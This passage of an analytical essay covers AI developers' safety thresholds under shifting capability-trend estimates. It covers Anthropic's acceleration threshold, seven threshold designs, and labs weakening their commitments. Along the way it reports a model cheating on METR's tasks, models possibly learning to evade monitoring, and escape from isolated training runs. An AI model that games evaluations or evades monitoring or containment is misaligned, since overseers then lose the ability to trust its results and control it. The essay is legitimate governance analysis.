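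The policy's other baseline, the pace to expect without AI, could be higher still. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed the same, the overall pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

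In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused the break. The argument uses the public version of ECI, where the 2024 speed-up that came with reasoning models was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the 2025 break could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

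This explanation is simple and fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It would also explain why the ratio falls when other developers' models are included. If it is right, Anthropic could be moving twice as fast and still not meet the threshold, because the cause would be a new training method rather than automated research. It fits less well with METR's finding that AI is now the main reason the pace remains high, but METR based that finding on evidence the public can't see.

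### A line inside the error bars

Under a simple assumption about the shape of METR's interval, with 1.9 as the middle value, the true AECI ratio has about a 40% chance of being above 2. To distinguish 1.9 from 2 with 95% confidence, METR would need an interval that extends only about 5% on either side of the estimate. Its actual interval extends 21% below and 47% above. Narrowing it that much would take about six times the precision, which would require roughly 37 times as many models over the same period if their errors were independent. Anthropic will never release that many, and even if it did, the choice of scale could still move the ratio from 1.1 to 2.9.

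The decision therefore depended on whether expected progress counted, whether Anthropic believed the trend would continue, and which earlier pace served as the baseline, none of which a benchmark measures. If only observed progress had counted, Anthropic could reasonably have said that it had not met the threshold, as it did in August. Because the rule included "or expect", a ratio of 1.9 and a belief that the trend would continue were enough. A strict reading of the baseline would have made a doubling harder to reach, because it compares progress with the fastest earlier pace.

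Who judged whether the threshold had been met also mattered. Cotra and Anthropic concluded in the same week that the company had met it, but Cotra relied on observed progress and Anthropic on expected progress. METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and its opinion had no formal force. Under the policy, the responsible scaling officer interprets the rules, and he and the chief executive approve the risk reports. They had reasons to lean either way, since declaring the threshold met brings extra work and scrutiny, while declaring it late would damage the policy's credibility.

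The practical effects were still unclear in mid-November. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by when. Without those details, outsiders cannot check whether the forecast came true.

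## How can thresholds be designed to work under a changing trend estimate?

Estimates of the doubling time will keep changing, so a safety threshold should still work when the current estimate turns out to be wrong. Companies and researchers have used or proposed seven main designs, which protect against different errors. A company can combine most of them.

### Trigger on ability and use the trend only for planning

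A company's safety duties can take effect when a model has a specific capability, whatever the trend predicted. The company then uses the trend only to decide when to start building safeguards and when to test next. The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* work this way. Under the framework, a group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

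A wrong doubling time can make safeguards late under this design, but it can't stop the duty from applying. However, the trigger depends on tests, which can miss new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. A level trigger can still work after such failures if someone notices them and the company is allowed to update the tests without changing the level.

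### Presume danger until tests rule it out

Most thresholds apply once evaluators have shown that a model is above a certain level. With the burden of proof reversed, the duty applies until they have shown that the model is below it. If T is the threshold and U is the upper end of the 95% interval for the model's time horizon, the duty applies unless

U < T

A saturated test suite gives no reliable upper limit, so it triggers the duty automatically.

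Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 16 hours. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, less than a third of the threshold, but the duty would have applied because the upper end of the confidence interval was 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January suite, which had more long tasks, raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes but lowered the upper end to about 12 hours, so the duty would no longer have applied. This rule gives a company a reason to pay for harder tests, which under the usual rule can only count against it.

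The burden of proof also matters when nobody can measure an ability. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity, which by Gallagher's reading required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. If OpenAI had been required to show that the model lacked this ability, the absence of a robust test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

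Anthropic adopted a version of this design in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold. This rule led the company to adopt precautionary safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the later rewrite of the policy, uses that episode in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to show what can go wrong. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can show neither low risk nor high risk. If an expensive duty applies throughout that zone, outsiders may think a company is raising false alarms, and its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the tests rule out the danger. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare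 our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

A company can reduce this pressure by requiring stronger evidence for stricter measures. Content filters and better security could apply by default, while a halt to training would require positive evidence of danger. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that, for automated research, earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger milder measures. The upper limit U should also allow for weak elicitation, which METR's intervals don't account for.

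### Fix the measurement in advance

Changes in tasks, scoring, token budgets and model dates have moved published doubling times, so a company or evaluator could settle those choices before it sees any results. It would keep a frozen set of anchor tasks and write down how it scores cheating and dates models. It would also publish one series with a constant token budget, to track the pace of progress, and another with the best tools and as many tokens as the model can benefit from, to find the level of capability. AISI already does something close to this, with capped token budgets for its time horizons and much larger budgets on its cyber ranges.

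If evaluators have to replace tasks, they can test the same models on the old and new suites and publish both slopes, as METR did in January. A company with a threshold based on the pace of progress could agree beforehand to keep using the old suite until a set date.

A fixed start date would have made AISI's revision smaller too. Suppose cyber horizons doubled every 11 months from early 2023 and every 4.7 months from about October 2024. A line fitted to models spread evenly from early 2023 to mid-2025 gives a doubling time of about 8.5 months. Adding six more months of models shortens it only to 7.3 months, because most of the line still covers the slower period. But a long window also hides a real acceleration. To catch this, evaluators could fit a second line to the latest 18 months, as long as they chose that length in advance as well.

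In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a fixed measure for the whole industry. His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before its later rounds of training. Its logarithm is the model's average loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower value means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at a score of about 0.76.

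*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The limit would not depend on a doubling time, task lengths or human baselines.

Manheim objects that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so the same total loss is divided among more tokens and the average is lower. For example, a model with a loss of 0.90 would score 0.69 if its developer split the same text into 30% more tokens. It would then appear to be inside Pachocki's window without predicting the text any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Companies also measure the score on their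 own private code, so for their scores to be comparable they would need a shared text that none of them could train on.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a harder problem in a reply on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. On Epoch AI's similar public index, the record rose by 15.5 points in the year after April 2024. Kaplan warned that if companies could not improve the earlier stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside perplexity, but unless these covered reinforcement learning from the start, the limit would mainly change how companies train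 their models.

Any frozen test also goes out of date. Anthropic explained in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. This is a good argument against freezing the tests for a dangerous ability, but a weaker one against using anchor tasks to measure pace, where consistency matters more than covering every new risk.

### Combine several indicators by a stated rule

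A threshold can depend on several measures, so that one faulty or saturated test suite doesn't determine the outcome. The rule for combining the measures matters as much as the measures themselves. Suppose a company has three independent measures, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 20% chance of flagging a safe one.

| The duty applies if | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm |
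|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator gives an alarm | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of the three do | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three do | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A company that is worried about missing a dangerous model should act when any one of the three alarms goes off. Waiting for two of the three is better when the resulting duty would be a heavy burden if applied by mistake. If the company chooses between these rules after seeing the results, it can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

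METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why evaluators need more than one measure. Cheating left METR without a usable time horizon for the model, but METR could still conclude from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The same case shows the weakness of an unstated rule. METR did not publish how much weight it gave each kind of evidence, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. The trend is a reasonable starting assumption about a new model, but it can't show whether that model has departed from the trend, which a threshold has to detect. A stated rule should therefore count only measurements of the model itself.

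AI benchmarks are also far from independent, because many test similar skills. If the three indicators in the example erred together half the time, the chance of all three missing a dangerous model would rise from 0.8% to 10.4%. Indicators based on different kinds of evidence, such as a test suite, an expert trial and records of internal use, are less likely to fail together.

The meaning of even a carefully chosen indicator can change. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A formula that always treats fewer incidents as lower risk would not account for this, so evaluators need to be able to revise the formula between assessments, but not during one.

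### Let assessments expire after a gain in capability

A safety assessment describes the models that existed when it was written, so it goes out of date sooner when progress is faster. It could expire when the best model's time horizon has doubled, rather than after a fixed period such as six months. The assessment would then last 8 months if the doubling time were 8 months, but only 4.7 months if the doubling time were 4.7. The schedule would adjust even if nobody had noticed the change in pace.

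Anthropic's earlier rule of testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute worked in much the same way. Its 2024 policy also required a new assessment once a model had accumulated six months of improvements after its main training. Anthropic's current policy requires risk reports every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which reconsiders its reports at least every six months and revises them when capabilities change.

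A rule for when safety tests expire leaves less room for dispute if it sets a number instead of using words such as "significantly". Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that the tests of the earlier model still applied, and later that it had run additional safety tests.

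A numerical rule needs a measurement precise enough to support it. Suppose the horizon estimates for two models are each typically off by half a doubling, and the errors are independent. The measured gain between the models is then typically off by 0.7 doublings. If a safety assessment expired at a measured gain of one doubling, the rule would miss half the models that had truly gained one doubling and would be triggered by 8% of those that had gained nothing. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the error. A calendar limit is still worth keeping as a backstop, so that an assessment expires after a measured doubling or six months, whichever comes first.

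Assessing models frequently can also leave too little time to do it well. Anthropic originally reassessed models after three months of such improvements, but lengthened the interval to six because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. If horizons doubled every three months, assessments that expired after one doubling would put teams back on the old three-month schedule. A short update that checks only what has changed would take less work than a full assessment each time.

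### Replace thresholds with safety cases or risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies the idea at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. It tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against misuse before release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

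Thresholds can be designed so that some decisions barely depend on the trend estimate. For example, OpenAI's central control system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An argument that a research run is safe can rest partly on that speed and on how well the run is isolated. Revising the doubling time changes neither, though a more capable model may be better at escaping.

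OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Anthropic has the same difficulty. In its current policy, it asks for a "strong argument" at each threshold and acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

Periodic risk reports cover all of a company's important models together. Anthropic's reports have to describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports can go out of date between issues. The evidence may be 30 days old at publication, and the next report may come six months later. Over those seven months, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold if the doubling time is 8 months and 2.8-fold if it is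 4.7 months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They also doubt that a report which finds an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would alarm people as much as a pause. But they became more favourable to the policy as they studied it, because the reports cover internal models and explain the company's decisions. They think being honest about constraints is better than leaving a promise in place that the company won't follow.

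### Give the decision to an outside body

Every design so far leaves choices about tests, evidence or timing to a company with a financial interest in the answer. An outside body with access to the company's data could make those choices instead. It could also see unreleased models, which public trend estimates don't include.

Anthropic's rules for reviewers partly achieve this. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers comment publicly on the reasoning and on what Anthropic has redacted, but Anthropic still decides what to do.

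Evaluators' access usually comes with conditions. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". It also says a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

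An independent auditor also needs a good standard to audit against. Gallagher describes a separate document, written by Anthropic to comply with California law, that defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows it, because it is so easy to follow. Gallagher proposes that someone else write the standards, as in financial auditing, where a non-profit board writes the accounting rules and a US regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods.

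Companies now support parts of this approach. OpenAI backs two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors, and Kaplan's December post raises the idea of placing evaluators inside companies. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations can do the work. Anthropic cites this shortage to explain why it does not commit to broader outside review, but Williams and Freund reply that promising to hire such reviewers would help create them.

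### A revision from 8 months to 4.7 under three designs

Suppose a company's best model has a one-hour cyber horizon, the dangerous level is 8 hours, and safeguards take nine months to build. Evaluators estimate a doubling time of 8 months, then publish the true figure, 4.7 months, six months later. Under the first estimate, the company expected to reach the dangerous level in month 24 and planned to start building safeguards in month 15. At the true rate, its models will reach that level in month 14.

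The next table compares three designs. With the reversed burden, the upper end of the interval is twice the estimate, so the duty applies from an estimated horizon of 4 hours, which the model reaches in month 9.4. With expiring assessments, the company reassesses after each doubling and uses the latest gain to update its plans, but the duty still applies at 8 hours.

| Design | Building starts | Safeguards ready | Model has to wait |
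|---|---|---|---|
| Level trigger, company ignores the revision | Month 14.1 | Month 23.1 | 9 months |
| Level trigger, company replans at the revision | Month 6 | Month 15 | 0.9 months |
| Reversed burden, company ignores the revision | Month 7 | Month 16 | 6.6 months |
| Reversed burden, company replans at the revision | Month 6 | Month 15 | 5.6 months |
| Expiring assessments | Month 4.7 | Month 13.7 | None |

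The level trigger works well only if the company updates its plans. Reversing the burden makes the outcome depend much less on the trend, but the model has to wait for months either way. That wait begins when the model's true horizon is only half the dangerous level. Expiring assessments do best here because the company sees the faster pace in its own results before anyone publishes it. With realistic measurement errors, one doubling would be weak evidence of a new pace, so the company might start later.

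### Fixed triggers or judgement

The company would have to observe each wait in the table while its rivals continued to develop their models. Anthropic's policy shows how difficult this can be. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company to holding back dangerous models that lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that commitment nine months later. Karnofsky wrote at the time that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing development or doing something almost as costly.

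He defends the change on its merits, arguing that a fixed commitment helps if its author predicted the future well, but can otherwise force a company into the wrong action or lead staff to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose. He also argues that such policies were mainly meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test ideas for regulation and build agreement about the risks, not mainly to produce a voluntary pause. He thinks the old policy achieved some of this, because it gave many teams a shared goal and so made Anthropic's defences against attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons stronger than they would otherwise have been. He is less sure that the results justified the effort.

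Critics reply that a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep doesn't bind anyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. Williams and Freund note that the policy always had an escape clause, but they agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding. A defender in the LessWrong discussion accepts that the original argument for these policies depended on governments turning them into law, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely.

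Anthropic had also changed its rules earlier as its models came close to them. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for autonomous replication, which would have required stronger safeguards, into a checkpoint that only prompts more tests and faster preparation. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave reasons for both changes, explaining for the second that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from employees stealing one. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had come to understand the risk better or had adopted a view that was convenient.

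Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own documents confirm that Anthropic made this change. Companies also sometimes tighten their safeguards under pressure, as OpenAI did when Astra approached the Critical threshold in August.

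A precise trigger doesn't prevent a company from breaking its promise. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later and argued that the limit did not apply to models for coding. A later model scored 49%. The exact number let outsiders see at once that the coding model was over the limit, which a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would not have done, but nobody had the power to stop the release.

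Judgement can also lead to more caution than a fixed test would. Anthropic activated ASL-3 and declared its pace threshold met before any clear measurement required either step. Neither decision forced it to stop development, so they are weak evidence of what a company would decide if the decision could halt a major training run.

A company can use precise triggers for duties that do little harm if carried out unnecessarily, such as running more tests, publishing the results or calling in an outside reviewer. It can use judgement for high-stakes decisions where the details matter, preferably with someone outside the company making the final decision. To limit last-minute changes, it could also promise that a weaker threshold will apply only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then still correct a mistaken rule, but the correction would not allow it to release a model that had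 already triggered the rule. Gallagher points out that the law does not currently stop companies from weakening their commitments when they become inconvenient.
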